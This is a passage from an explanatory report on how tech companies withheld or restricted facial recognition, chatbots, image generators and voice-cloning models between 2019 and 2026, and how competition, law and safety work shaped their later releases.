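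The inventory did not show that the FBI was matching faces, so it does not prove a reversal. But Amazon's explanation was narrower than its 2020 sentence, which simply referred to police use of its facial recognition technology. Outsiders can do little to check compliance. Andy Jassy, who then ran Amazon's cloud business, told the PBS programme *Frontline* in early 2020 that he did not think the company knew how many police departments used the technology.

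In August 2023 The Verge and the British newsroom Liberty Investigates reported that IBM had signed a £54.7 million contract with the Home Office, the British interior ministry, to develop a national biometrics platform. The platform would match fingerprints, and later faces, for police and immigration officials. IBM replied that the work was consistent with its 2020 commitment, which concerned "general purpose" facial recognition. It said the platform compared suspects with a database of fingerprints and photographs, and could not take in the video needed to search for faces in a crowd.

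IBM's defence accurately reflects the wording of its letter. A matching system for one government is not a general-purpose product, and searching for a suspect's photograph is not necessarily mass surveillance. Still, anyone who read in 2020 that IBM was leaving the facial recognition business would have been surprised to learn that it was building facial recognition for the police three years later. The contract was also worth far more than the business IBM gave up appeared to be. It is fairer to call this a partial reversal than a broken promise, because IBM resumed supplying facial recognition to police in a way its letter had not ruled out.

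Microsoft, by contrast, added restrictions. In June 2022 it announced it would retire the parts of its face software that guessed a person's emotional state, gender, age and similar attributes. It had reached much the same view of emotion reading as Google's internal committees. It also required new customers to apply for access to its remaining facial recognition features and describe their intended use, and gave existing customers a year to do the same. In May 2024 it extended its ban on facial recognition by or for US police to Azure OpenAI Service, through which it sells OpenAI's models. A separate clause barred police worldwide from using the service for real-time facial recognition on body and dashboard cameras in uncontrolled surroundings.

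These later limits matter because general AI models that can interpret images could have become a way around the 2020 promise. Police outside the United States may still use the service with fixed cameras in controlled places, such as an office. The refusal Microsoft was extending had cost it no existing police business, so it was easier to keep than a promise that requires a company to turn away a paying customer every year.

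### Axon and the body camera

Axon, the American maker of Taser stun guns, had more at stake because its business is selling equipment to the police. It is also a leading supplier of body cameras, and could have added facial recognition to thousands of them with a software update. In 2019 its outside ethics board advised against this, finding the technology not reliable enough to justify its use. The board wanted evidence of benefit and proper public consent before any police force adopted it. Axon accepted the advice that June and said it would not sell face matching on its cameras for the time being. This was closer to a free choice than the three decisions of 2020, because no mass protest was under way and Axon had paid for the advice itself.

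In June 2022 nine members of Axon's AI ethics board resigned after the company announced plans for a drone armed with a Taser, which the board had advised against. In December 2025 about 50 police officers in Edmonton, Canada, began a trial of Axon body cameras that could recognise faces. The software compared the people they met with a watch list of roughly 7,000 people whom the police had flagged as dangerous or who had outstanding warrants for serious crimes. AP reported that officers would receive no alerts while on patrol, and that the police would review the matches later.

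Rick Smith, Axon's chief executive, called the trial early-stage field research and not a product launch. He argued that testing outside the United States would help the company learn how the technology performed and what safeguards it needed. Barry Friedman, the law professor who had led the ethics board, told AP he was worried about Axon going ahead without enough public debate, testing and expert vetting. He wanted to see evidence that the benefits justified using the technology.

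Axon's original refusal was conditional, and the software had improved since 2019, so a new trial could be consistent with that refusal. But a company acting on better evidence would normally publish the evidence before the trial, and most of the board members who might have judged it had left. Axon did not make the matching software and declined to name its supplier, which made outside judgment even harder.

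### Who supplied the police instead

Police forces could still easily get facial recognition after June 2020, because specialist companies were already selling it to them. NEC of Japan and Idemia of France were established suppliers. Clearview AI had built a search engine from billions of photographs copied from websites and social networks without asking the people in them. Its chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, claimed about 2,400 law-enforcement agencies as users in 2020 and about 3,100 a year later. In March 2023 he told the BBC that Clearview had run nearly a million searches for American police. These figures come from the company, which had an interest in appearing widely used, but police in Miami confirmed to the BBC that they used the software for every type of crime.

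An arrest in Detroit showed how little the withdrawals affected existing police practice. In January 2020, police there arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, after software wrongly matched his driving-licence photograph to a blurred image of a shoplifter. The New York Times reported the case two weeks after the June announcements. The system came from a contractor, DataWorks Plus, and used algorithms from NEC and an American company, Rank One Computing, and none of the three companies that had just held back had supplied it.

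No complete count of police facial recognition searches exists for the United States, but the available evidence suggests that use has increased. In January 2026 a federal inventory named NEC as the supplier of Mobile Fortify, an app that immigration officers use to identify people by pointing a phone at them. In Britain, where London's Metropolitan Police uses NEC software to scan crowds, The Guardian and Liberty Investigates found that police live facial recognition cameras scanned nearly 4.7 million faces in 2024, more than twice as many as in 2023.

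The companies left too small a gap for the specialists' growth to count strictly as substitution. Amazon had only a handful of publicly known police customers, Microsoft had none in the United States, and the specialists would probably have grown anyway. The moratoria did have some local effect. The sheriff's office in Oregon, Amazon's first police customer for Rekognition, said it would suspend its use of the product. Amazon's absence may also have had effects that are hard to measure, because a service that costs a few dollars a month and needs no special equipment could have spread to thousands of small police departments that could not afford a specialist's system.

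Laws reached further than company promises because a city's ban on police facial recognition applies to every supplier. San Francisco passed one in 2019 and Boston in June 2020. But politicians can reverse themselves too, as Virginia and New Orleans did in 2022 when they loosened strict limits amid worries about crime. Smith was right that specialists would keep the market if the large companies left, but his own company's restraint did little to advance his argument that Congress had to act, and Congress did not act in the time the moratoria gave it.

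### Meta deletes a billion faceprints

Facebook had used facial recognition since 2010 to suggest the names of people in photographs, and more than a third of its daily users had opted in. On 2 November 2021 the company, which had renamed itself Meta five days earlier, announced that it would shut the system down and delete the face templates of more than a billion people. As a result, the automatic photo descriptions that Facebook read out to blind users could no longer name the people in a picture.

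The company cited growing public concern and the lack of clear rules from regulators. It also had other reasons to shut the system down. A $5 billion settlement with the Federal Trade Commission in 2019 required it to get "affirmative express consent" before scanning users' faces, according to Gizmodo (2026). In the weeks before the announcement, former employee Frances Haugen had released internal documents about harm to users, which brought the company some of the worst publicity in its history. The company had also just paid for its past use of faceprints in Illinois.

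Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, passed in 2008, requires companies to notify people in writing and get their written consent before collecting their faceprints. Anyone whose rights a company violates can sue it for $1,000 if it was negligent and $5,000 if it was reckless or acted on purpose. When a feature scans millions of people by default, the total can reach billions of dollars. Facebook users sued in 2015, and the company fought the case for years before agreeing to settle. A federal judge approved the $650 million settlement in February 2021, eight months before the shutdown.

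Texas has a similar law with a penalty of up to $25,000 for each violation, but only the state's attorney general can enforce it. In February 2022, after Meta had announced the deletion, he sued the company over faceprints it had collected in earlier years. Meta agreed in July 2024 to pay $1.4 billion over five years and admitted no wrongdoing.

It is difficult to tell how far Meta acted from conscience and how far to avoid legal costs. Nothing obliged it to shut the system down worldwide, since it could have asked for proper consent or switched the feature off in a few states. But by 2021 photo tagging had become less important to its business, while the possible penalties were no less serious. The same kind of law also restrained Clearview, a facial recognition specialist that had shown no wish to hold back and had not followed the example of IBM and Amazon. In 2022 Clearview settled an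 ACLU lawsuit in Illinois by agreeing to stop selling its database to most private companies in the United States and, for five years, to police in Illinois.

Meta shut down one large service and deleted its faceprints, but it told The New York Times that it would keep DeepFace, the algorithm behind the system. It did not rule out facial recognition in future products, and in its announcement it named identity checks and the recovery of locked accounts as uses that might be worth keeping.

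### The return, and the glasses

Meta brought facial recognition back in October 2024 for the purposes it had hinted at. Scammers were using pictures of celebrities in advertisements to lure victims, so Meta began comparing the faces in advertisements its systems flagged as suspicious with the celebrities' profile pictures on Facebook and Instagram. It also began testing short video selfies as a way for people to prove that a locked account was theirs. Meta said it would delete the facial data immediately after each comparison, whether or not it found a match.

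These uses carry less risk than naming strangers in photographs. The scam check covered about 50,000 public figures at first, and the selfie check compares a person with their own account. Meta was also more cautious where the law was stricter. It left Illinois and Texas out of the first tests, along with Britain, the European Union and South Korea, where it did not yet have regulators' approval. In March 2025 it extended the scam check to Britain and the EU but asked public figures there to opt in, whereas elsewhere it had enrolled them automatically and let them opt out.

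Facial recognition was a much harder question for smart glasses, because the wearer can point a camera at anyone. Andrew Bosworth had recognised the controversy in 2021, and Meta left facial recognition out of the first Ray-Ban glasses that year. In 2024 two Harvard students connected a pair of Meta's glasses to PimEyes, a public face search website, and to a language model and databases of personal details. They could then look at strangers on the street and learn their names, and sometimes their addresses and telephone numbers. They chose not to release the software.

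In February 2026 The New York Times reported that Meta planned to add facial recognition to its glasses, possibly within the year. An internal document about timing described a "dynamic political environment" in which the likely critics would be busy with other things. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, asked federal and state regulators to stop the plan and wrote that the feature "must not be allowed to reach the market" (EPIC, 2026). In March three Democratic senators, Edward Markey, Ron Wyden and Jeff Merkley, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg. They accepted that the technology might help blind people but warned that a wearer could scan thousands of faces in a day and that passers-by would have no practical way to consent (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

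The document is rare evidence of why a company held a product back. The plan to launch the feature while critics were distracted suggests that Meta had kept it off the market in large part because of how it expected them to react. If Meta had held back because it believed the feature was wrong, it would not have mattered whether critics were distracted.

On 4 June 2026 WIRED revealed that parts of the feature were already on people's phones. According to the summary of the findings in Android Authority's *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* (2026), the code was inactive in the Meta AI app, which works with the glasses and has more than 50 million downloads. The feature, which Meta called NameTag internally, consisted of three AI models, one to detect a face, one to crop it and one to turn it into a faceprint. The app would compare that faceprint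 with others stored on the phone and alert the wearer to a match. A version from May used the name "Connections" and invited users to remember people they had met.

Meta's spokesman, Ryan Daniels, said that the code was only exploratory, that nothing had shipped to consumers and that Meta was not building a central face database. The last point has some weight, because a phone that recognises only people its owner has met is less dangerous than a search engine that can identify anybody. But Constantin (2026), in *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app*, reported that the system also stored faces it did not recognise. The people in front of the glasses would have no choice about this, even if their faces were kept on the phone. Meta had also been distributing the components since January while publicly saying it was still thinking through facial recognition.

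The day after WIRED's report, Meta released a version of the app without the code but denied that the timing was related. *One day after discovery, Meta pulls facial recognition code* (Ars Technica, 2026) reported that Andy Stone, Meta's vice president of communications, told WIRED the feature was purely exploratory and that Meta had made no final decision on what to do, "if anything". Exposure is still the most likely trigger, since the code had been in the app for about five months. Meta did not promise to abandon the feature or set a condition for bringing it back, and it could easily restore the unused code it had removed.

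Later news was mixed. *Smart glasses privacy reckoning* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July Meta made the recording light on its glasses harder to tamper with, while it tested always-on "super-sensing" glasses. The New York courts banned smart glasses from their 1,240 courthouses. In August, *Meta Patents AI Glasses to Use Facial Recognition to Identify People* (Cox, 2026) described a newly published Meta patent for a system that would recognise people at an event and assemble clips of them into a highlight reel. Companies patent many things they never sell, so the patent shows only continuing interest.

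By September Meta was also being sued over software it had not released. AV Club's *More parents sue Meta over how it treats their children* reported a suit by two parents and their children in Illinois and California. *Meta sued over alleged facial recognition training for smart glasses* (Kimery, 2026) described an allegation that Meta had extracted biometric information from Facebook and Instagram photographs for the system. If a court accepts that claim, Meta could be liable for building the feature even if it never switches it on. Companies would then have a legal reason to stop during development, much earlier than in most of the decisions described so far.

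Meta presented new glasses at its annual conference on 23 September 2026. Huamani and Ortutay's *Meta bets big on wearable AI, new AI agent* (2026) reported better navigation, a hearing-aid function and a version that plays audio but cannot record video, and mentioned no facial recognition. Meta was thus still withholding the feature, but had made no public commitment to do so. Even without facial recognition, recording with smart glasses led to legal trouble. Geo News' *Meta, Ray-Ban face lawsuit in Germany over smart glasses* (2026) reported that in November Germany's federation of consumer organisations sued the maker of Ray-Ban in Berlin and announced a similar case against Meta. The federation argued that a blinking light a few millimetres wide does not tell bystanders they are being filmed. Facial recognition would add a further obstacle in Europe, where data protection law generally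 forbids companies to identify people from biometric data without their explicit consent.

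## Chatbots and image generators held back until rivals released theirs

When Amazon and IBM stopped offering facial recognition to the police, specialist companies were already selling it. But most people could not get anything comparable to the chatbots that Google and Anthropic held back, so those decisions kept a new kind of product from the public until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Companies had also held back image generators until that August, when the start-up Stability AI let anyone download Stable Diffusion.

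### Google's chatbots, 2020 to 2022

On 28 January 2020, Google announced Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters, trained on 40 billion words of public social media conversation. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) asked people to judge whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation, then averaged the two percentages. A dummy program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok" made sense 70% of the time but was never specific, so it averaged 35%. Meena averaged 79%, compared with 86% for people and 56% for the best of the older chatbots.

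These scores did not measure whether replies were harmful or true. In *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything*, Adiwardana and Luong (2020) wrote that Google was not offering a public demo because of safety and bias challenges, but might share the trained model within months to help research.

The Meena team wanted at least a limited release, like the one OpenAI had given GPT-2. Google's leaders refused on the grounds that the chatbot did not meet the company's AI principles on safety and fairness. Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager on the project, gave this account in *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a Wall Street Journal report from March 2023 republished by Fox Business.

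Daniel De Freitas, who had started the project, continued it with Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer design behind modern language models. They enlarged the chatbot and renamed it LaMDA, and Google showed two recorded conversations with it at its annual conference in May 2021. The pair pressed Google to give outside researchers access and to build LaMDA into Google Assistant, which more than 500 million people used every month. Later they also pressed for a public demonstration. The Assistant team ran some experiments, but executives would not let the public use LaMDA. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, personally asked the two researchers to stay but did not promise a release. They left in late 2021 and founded Character, which put its own chatbots online the next year.

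Google's research lends some support to its official reason. *LaMDA* (January 2022) reports that making the model larger improved its conversation but did less for safety and factual accuracy. Google got better results by adding a filter, trained on people's judgments, to remove unsafe replies, and by letting the model consult outside tools such as a search system and a calculator. The company therefore had partial remedies ten months before ChatGPT appeared.

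Google considered releasing a version of LaMDA at its May 2022 conference. Blake Lemoine, an engineer who had come to believe that the chatbot was sentient, said the company dropped the idea when his conclusions began to cause controversy inside Google. Google later fired him, so he is not a neutral witness. By October, before ChatGPT came out, Google had begun a restricted release that let people try LaMDA in three narrow demonstrations in an app called AI Test Kitchen. Google (2022) described the safety filters it had added and wrote that outside feedback was now the most helpful next step.

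Google also had commercial reasons to wait. Current and former employees told the Journal that executives feared for the company's reputation and search advertising. Grant and Metz of The New York Times reported that advertising brought in more than 80% of revenue, and that people who get a direct answer from a chatbot have less reason to click on ads. Google would probably have been cautious about LaMDA even if nobody there had worried about fairness, so the case is weaker evidence of restraint than the committee's veto on lending software, which lost the company a customer.

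### "Code red" and the launch of Bard

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. At a Google staff meeting in December, an employee asked whether the company had missed an opportunity with LaMDA. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI work, replied that Google had to act "more conservatively than a small startup" because of the "reputational risk", according to a CNBC account that Entrepreneur quoted. 9to5Google's *Google looking into AI chat space for 2023* (2022) reports that he also warned that chatbots make things up, and joked that one might say elephants lay the largest eggs.

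Management was already moving faster than Dean's answer suggested. It had declared a "code red". Grant and Metz, who obtained a memo and a recording, reported that Pichai had upended the work of many groups. Staff from research, Trust and Safety, and other departments moved to new AI products. Tabahriti reported in *Google called on cofounders Larry Page and Sergey Brin in ChatGPT fightback* that Google also asked its two founders for help.

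Bloomberg gave the fullest account of what changed, based on interviews with 18 current and former workers and a review of internal documents. Insurance Journal reprinted it as *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023). Google scored each product's readiness in several categories. In December Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, told the group responsible for upholding the AI principles that some compromises might be necessary. Products would still need to score 100% on child safety, but "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough on fairness, where Google might otherwise have waited for 99%. Employees also said leaders expected the public to forgive the faults of anything Google called an experiment.

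Google announced on 6 February 2023 that it was testing Bard, a chatbot that used some of LaMDA's technology. Later that month an employee wrote in an internal group that Bard was "worse than useless" and asked the company not to launch it. Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message. Another tester reported that Bard's instructions for landing a plane would regularly have caused a crash. In March members of Gennai's team submitted a risk evaluation concluding that Bard was not ready, and people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that she overruled it. Gennai replied that the decision was not hers alone. She said she had added risks to the reviewers' list and passed it to senior leaders, who approved a limited, experimental launch with stronger guardrails and disclaimers. Google opened Bard to users in the United States and Britain on 21 March.

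Better safeguards account for part of this reversal. Google said it had improved LaMDA's safety and accuracy over several years, and some employees thought Bard was safer than competing chatbots. But if Bard had met Google's old standard, Gennai would have had no reason to propose a lower one. Google told the Journal that, because of the excitement about the technology, it wanted to give Bard to testers even if it was not perfect. ChatGPT's release best explains the timing of Google's launch, though the earlier safety work helps explain how Google had a product ready within four months.

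A rival's release mattered to Google for two reasons. Microsoft was adding OpenAI's technology to its Bing search engine, so waiting now put Google's main business at risk. And people who wanted a chatbot could already use one that invented facts, so withholding Bard protected them much less than withholding LaMDA had. Three years later, Fortune (2025) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had declared his own "code red" as Google's Gemini gained ground, and had promised staff a new reasoning model within a week.

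### Anthropic and the first Claude

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in early 2021, had about 50 staff when it finished training its first Claude chatbot in the summer of 2022. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, decided to continue internal safety tests rather than release it. Perrigo reported in *Inside Anthropic*, a 2024 TIME profile, that Amodei wanted to avoid triggering a race to build larger and perhaps more dangerous systems. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, and Anthropic released Claude on 14 March 2023.

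In a February 2026 podcast interview reported by NDTV, Amodei recalled that Anthropic waited until someone else released a chatbot, then concluded that it could release its own because the arms race had begun. The company had given a similar explanation in March 2023, when it wrote that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. The months of testing may well have made Claude safer, but under either explanation, the release did not depend on the results.

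Anthropic was more consistent than Google in releasing its chatbot after ChatGPT. Anthropic had waited to avoid starting a race, and that reason no longer applied once the race had started. Google's reason for waiting was that its chatbots were not safe and fair enough, and the release of ChatGPT did not change that.

Perrigo estimated that the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, and Amodei said in 2026 that the company had probably given up the lead in consumer AI. Nobody can know, though, how a chatbot from such a small company would have done. Anthropic also gained from waiting, because many people concerned with AI safety took the decision as a sign that the company put safety ahead of money. By mid-2024 Anthropic had raised more than $7 billion and mostly kept that reputation.

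People disagree more about whether the wait did any good. Amodei estimated that "probably the world gained a few months". The argument for his estimate is that Google's reaction to ChatGPT showed a popular chatbot was enough to start a race, and that Claude could have started one in the summer. The argument's weak point is its assumption that the public would have taken to Claude as quickly as to ChatGPT.

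The opposing argument is that the race began anyway, so Anthropic only changed who started it. Anthropic may even have made it start sooner. The Atlantic reported in November 2023 that OpenAI had rushed to release ChatGPT partly because it had heard that Anthropic was developing a chatbot. If so, Claude put pressure on OpenAI even while unreleased. Releasing Claude would presumably have added to that pressure, so the report doesn't show that withholding it was a mistake. It is a better argument against building such a model at all, and some of the critics Perrigo cites say that Anthropic adds to the competitive pressure simply by creating frontier models.

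Amodei compared his choice to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two prisoners each decide whether to betray the other. Each does better by betraying, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off if both betray than if both stay silent. On this view, each AI company gains by releasing first, even though all of them would prefer a slower race. Anthropic held back alone, which put it in the worst position in the game, that of a prisoner who stays silent while the other betrays.

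The benefit of Anthropic's delay was likely to be short. OpenAI had not agreed to wait, and Anthropic had not publicly offered to hold back if others did, so the delay could last only until the next company was ready. Whether a few months were worth billions of dollars depends on what people did with them, and in 2022 governments and the public mostly did not know there was anything to prepare for. Perrigo noted that ChatGPT alerted regulators to the risks Amodei had worried about for years. Amodei told him in 2024 that waiting was probably right but "not totally clear-cut".

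Anthropic stopped letting others release first. Its Claude 3, released in March 2024, was by some measures the most capable model available to the public.

### DALL-E 2, Stable Diffusion and realistic faces

OpenAI previewed DALL-E 2, which produces pictures from written descriptions, in April 2022. As with GPT-3, it kept the model on its own servers and limited who could use it and what they could make. OpenAI changed these limits several times in six months.

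| Date (2022) | Who could use DALL-E 2 | Rule on realistic faces |
|---|---|---|
| April | About 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users | Users must not share them |
| 18 May | Up to 1,000 more people a week | Users must not share them |
| June | Still a closed test | Users may share invented faces; filters reject public figures and uploaded faces |
| 20 July | A million people from the waiting list | Filters reject public figures and uploaded faces |
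| About 20 September | Over a million users | Users may upload and edit photographs of faces |
| 28 September | Anyone who signs up | Users may upload and edit photographs of faces |

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion between the July and September changes. It first gave the model to just over a thousand researchers, then published the weights for everyone on 22 August. The model lacked the filters that stopped DALL-E 2 from depicting public figures (ETCentric, *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator*, 2022). Anybody with a powerful enough graphics card could now run it at home (Willison, *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, 2022).

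Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* describes two safeguards: a licence that makes users responsible for ethical and legal use, and a classifier that removes unwanted images. Users could readily adjust the classifier, and nobody could stop them from removing it when they ran the model on their own computers.

About four weeks later, OpenAI let DALL-E 2 users edit photographs of real faces. PetaPixel's *AI Image Generator DALL-E Now Allows Users to Edit Human Faces* (2022) quotes the company, which credited improvements to its safety system and mentioned requests from users, including a reconstructive surgeon who used DALL-E to help patients visualise results. Creative Bloq wrote that rivals with fewer restrictions were probably another big influence. It added that many people had already found ways around the ban, and that OpenAI had no practical way to enforce its new rule against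 uploading pictures of people without their consent.

The best evidence that safeguards mattered predates Stable Diffusion's release. In June, when OpenAI first let testers share realistic faces of people who did not exist, it tied the change to two measures. According to Vice's *DALL-E Is Now Generating Realistic Faces of Fake People*, the system now rejected attempts to depict any public figure, not only political ones, and refused uploads of faces. Both measures were still in force when OpenAI invited a million people in July, according to its *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022).

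OpenAI also had some data on misuse. *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (Jang, 2022) reported that the company had flagged fewer than 0.05% of downloaded or publicly shared images, and that human reviewers had confirmed violations in about 30% of those. Users had created 3 million images by then, so there were fewer than 450 confirmed violations. But most of these users were people OpenAI had chosen, and all of them could lose their accounts, so their behaviour was a poor guide to what the general public would do.

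The September changes look more like a response to competition. OpenAI again credited better safeguards, including more robust filters and new ways to detect misuse, but it now allowed the face uploads it had blocked as a precaution in June. By then, anyone determined to alter a photograph of a real person could use Stable Diffusion, so the ban protected fewer people than before and OpenAI lost more customers by keeping it. Better safeguards and competition could both explain the change, and the timing suggests that Stable Diffusion at least hastened it.

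The waiting list probably had a third cause, the cost of running the model. OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) credits safety improvements for opening the service to everyone, but its timeline also notes that charging for images had "enabled onboarding over 1 million users". OpenAI might have admitted people slowly even if it had been sure the model was safe.

### Imagen and Parti

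Google had image generators at least as good as DALL-E 2 but at first gave the public no access to them. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (Saharia, Chan and colleagues, 2022) introduced Imagen in May 2022. Imagen scored 7.27 and DALL-E 2 scored 10.39 on a standard measure of how closely generated images resemble real ones, where lower is better. Human raters also preferred Imagen's pictures on a set of 200 test descriptions.

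Saharia and colleagues gave several reasons for not releasing Imagen's code or a public demonstration. People could use the model for harassment and misinformation. Part of its training data came from LAION-400M, a collection of web images and captions in which an earlier audit had found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes. The team's checks showed that Imagen tended to give people lighter skin and to match professions to Western gender stereotypes. It was also worse at depicting people than other subjects. Raters asked which of two images looked more real picked Imagen's over a genuine photograph about 39% of the time, and about 44% when the descriptions did not mention people.

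A month later Google described Parti, which used a different method. *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) cites similar concerns about bias and calls Parti a research prototype. Before any release, the team planned to measure the biases more carefully and to try filtering users' requests and the resulting images. Neither team set a test that its model had to pass, so outsiders could not tell how close either was to release. According to a Washington Post report that Slashdot quoted, Google and Meta both said their image generators were not ready for the public, while start-ups went ahead.

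ChatGPT affected Google's image work too. Grant and Metz reported that the code red included orders to build products that create images, but Google moved more slowly with these than with Bard. It offered Imagen to selected cloud customers in 2023 and added a later version to Bard in February 2024, about 20 months after the first paper. By then Imagen had filters against depicting named people and an invisible watermark marking its images as synthetic. Improved safeguards are a more plausible explanation for this release than for Bard's, because Google took longer and added protections of the kind the Parti team had planned. Google also had less reason to hurry, since an image generator posed little threat to search. It still had to suspend Gemini's images of people later that month.

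### Rules on real people after 2022

OpenAI stopped loosening its rules to match Stable Diffusion. When it released DALL-E 3 in autumn 2023, it declined requests that named a public figure. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* describes several protections, including refusals by ChatGPT, software that checks requests before they reach the model, and lists of blocked terms. A company that hosts its model can keep stricter rules than a freely downloadable rival as long as customers value something else about its service.

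The larger relaxation came in March 2025, when OpenAI built a new image generator into ChatGPT. It stopped blocking images of adult public figures as a group and let those who objected opt out. Joanne Jang, who had written the 2022 update on DALL-E 2 and now led work on model behaviour, said OpenAI was moving from blanket refusals to a more precise approach aimed at preventing real harm. OpenAI also faced more competition. Since August 2024, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, had produced pictures of politicians with few restrictions. OpenAI was stricter with video. Its Sora app, launched in September 2025, allowed living people to appear only with their consent, and in October OpenAI paused depictions of Martin Luther King Jr. at his estate's request.

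In January 2026 governments put pressure on X, the social network that hosts Grok, after users of the chatbot had turned photographs of real women and children into sexualised images. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and regulators elsewhere opened investigations. X first limited image generation to paying subscribers, then announced that it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. Since May 2026 the US Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request.

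## Voice-cloning tools kept from the public

Voice-cloning software reads any text aloud in a particular person's voice. In 2023 and 2024, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI described models that could do this from a few seconds of recorded speech, and all three kept that ability from the general public. Start-ups were selling voice cloning to anybody with a web browser, but these companies held back much longer than Google, which had given up its caution about chatbots within months of a rival's launch. Neither Microsoft nor Meta appears to have released the models it described.

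### How three seconds can be enough

Text-to-speech software used to need clean studio recordings, and often further training for each new voice. *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced Microsoft's VALL-E, which avoided both by treating speech as a sequence that a language model can continue, much as GPT-2 continued a paragraph.

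VALL-E uses a compression program that turns each second of sound into 75 groups of eight numbers. It learned to predict these numbers by training on 60,000 hours of English audiobooks read by about 7,000 people. To copy a new voice, the user supplies three seconds of speech, a transcript of it and the text to read out. VALL-E treats the three seconds as the start of a longer recording and predicts how that recording would continue. It predicts the first number in each group, one group at a time, which determines the pace and much of the speaker's identity. It then predicts the other seven, which add finer detail. The compression program turns the numbers back into sound.

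VALL-E could imitate new speakers from a sample of their voice, without retraining, because it had already learned from thousands of readers how voices differ. It also reproduced the emotion in the sample and the echo of the room where it was recorded.

Wang and colleagues warned that people could use such a model to impersonate a speaker or fool systems that identify customers by voice. Both soon happened with other software. In February 2023 the reporter Joseph Cox used a clone of his own voice to get into his account at Lloyds Bank in Britain. In January 2024 voters in New Hampshire received automated calls that used a clone of President Joe Biden's voice to urge them not to vote in the state's primary. The Federal Communications Commission made AI voices in such calls illegal the next month, as Slator's *OpenAI Cautiously Debuts Multilingual Generative Voice Engine* noted. Fraudsters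 also call people in a relative's cloned voice and claim to be in jail or in hospital.

### Microsoft and Meta keep their models in the laboratory

Microsoft followed VALL-E with VALL-E 2, and Meta built a rival called Voicebox. The research teams tested all three models on audiobook readers whose voices were not in the training data. Listeners rated from 1 to 5 how much the copies, and real recordings of the same readers, sounded like the original samples. A separate panel of listeners rated each model, so the scores are comparable only within a row.

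| Model | Sample used in the test | Score for the copy | Score for real speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| VALL-E (January 2023) | 3 seconds | 4.38 | 4.5 |
| Voicebox (June 2023) | 3 seconds | 3.71 | 4.01 |
| VALL-E 2 (June 2024) | One sentence, about 4 to 10 seconds | 4.61 | 4.13 |

VALL-E 2 scored higher than real speech, and *VALL-E 2* (2024) calls the result human parity. A copy can probably outscore the real person on this test because it imitates the mood and pace of the sample that listeners compare it with, while a second real recording may sound different. The result was less clear for speakers with varied accents. The best version of VALL-E 2 tied with real speech at 4.47 when given three-second samples, but scored 4.26 against 4.74 for real speech with ten-second samples.

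The panelists did not know the speakers. A mother might notice flaws in a copy of her son's voice that a stranger would miss, or she might notice fewer if she were panicking on a poor phone line.

Wang and colleagues suggested building a detector for speech generated by VALL-E but did not discuss whether to release the model. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that Microsoft had kept VALL-E from the public because of the potential for misuse. Microsoft was more explicit about VALL-E 2, calling it "purely a research project" and saying it had no plans to put the model into a product or open it to the public. The VALL-E 2 paper recommends that any real-world version include a way to confirm that speakers approve the use of their voice.

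In *Introducing Voicebox* (2023), Meta claimed that its model could imitate a voice from a two-second sample. The company withheld the model and its code "because of the potential risks of misuse". The Independent quoted that statement and noted that Meta had not pointed to specific harms. Meta instead published audio samples and a research paper, and described a classifier that could tell Voicebox's output from real speech.

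Withholding these models hindered research. A speech recogniser got 1.9% of Voicebox's words wrong, compared with 5.9% of VALL-E's. But Le, Vyas and colleagues (2023) had to leave VALL-E out of the listening test in their *Voicebox* paper because they could not get the model. Outsiders, in turn, could not generate new Voicebox speech, disguise it and see whether Meta's classifier still worked. Zellers had raised this objection to withholding GPT-2.

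Microsoft and Meta later offered related tools with consent checks. *Audiobox* (2023), by much of the Voicebox team, described a successor that could also produce other kinds of sound. In a public demo of the successor, Meta required users to read a rapidly changing prompt aloud, so that they could not easily submit a recording of someone else. Microsoft already sold voice copying under the consent rules that its Sensitive Uses panel had set in 2021. By 2024 it also offered approved customers Personal Voice, which needed about a minute of speech and a recorded statement of consent. Both companies were therefore stricter about particular research models than about voice copying in general.

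### OpenAI's Voice Engine returns as Custom Voices

OpenAI sold speech generated by its Voice Engine model while holding back the model's ability to copy a voice of the customer's choice. The company first developed Voice Engine in late 2022. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024), the model powered ChatGPT's voice mode from September 2023 and a text-to-speech service from November. Customers could choose only from preset voices, which OpenAI had made with professional actors.

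OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024), published on 29 March, revealed Voice Engine, a voice-cloning tool that needed a 15-second sample. OpenAI described the speech as natural-sounding and very similar to the original speaker, but published no test scores. A small group of partners had been trying the tool since late 2023. The video company HeyGen used it to translate recordings while keeping the speaker's voice. Doctors at Lifespan, an American health system, used audio from a school project video to restore the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech to a brain tumour.

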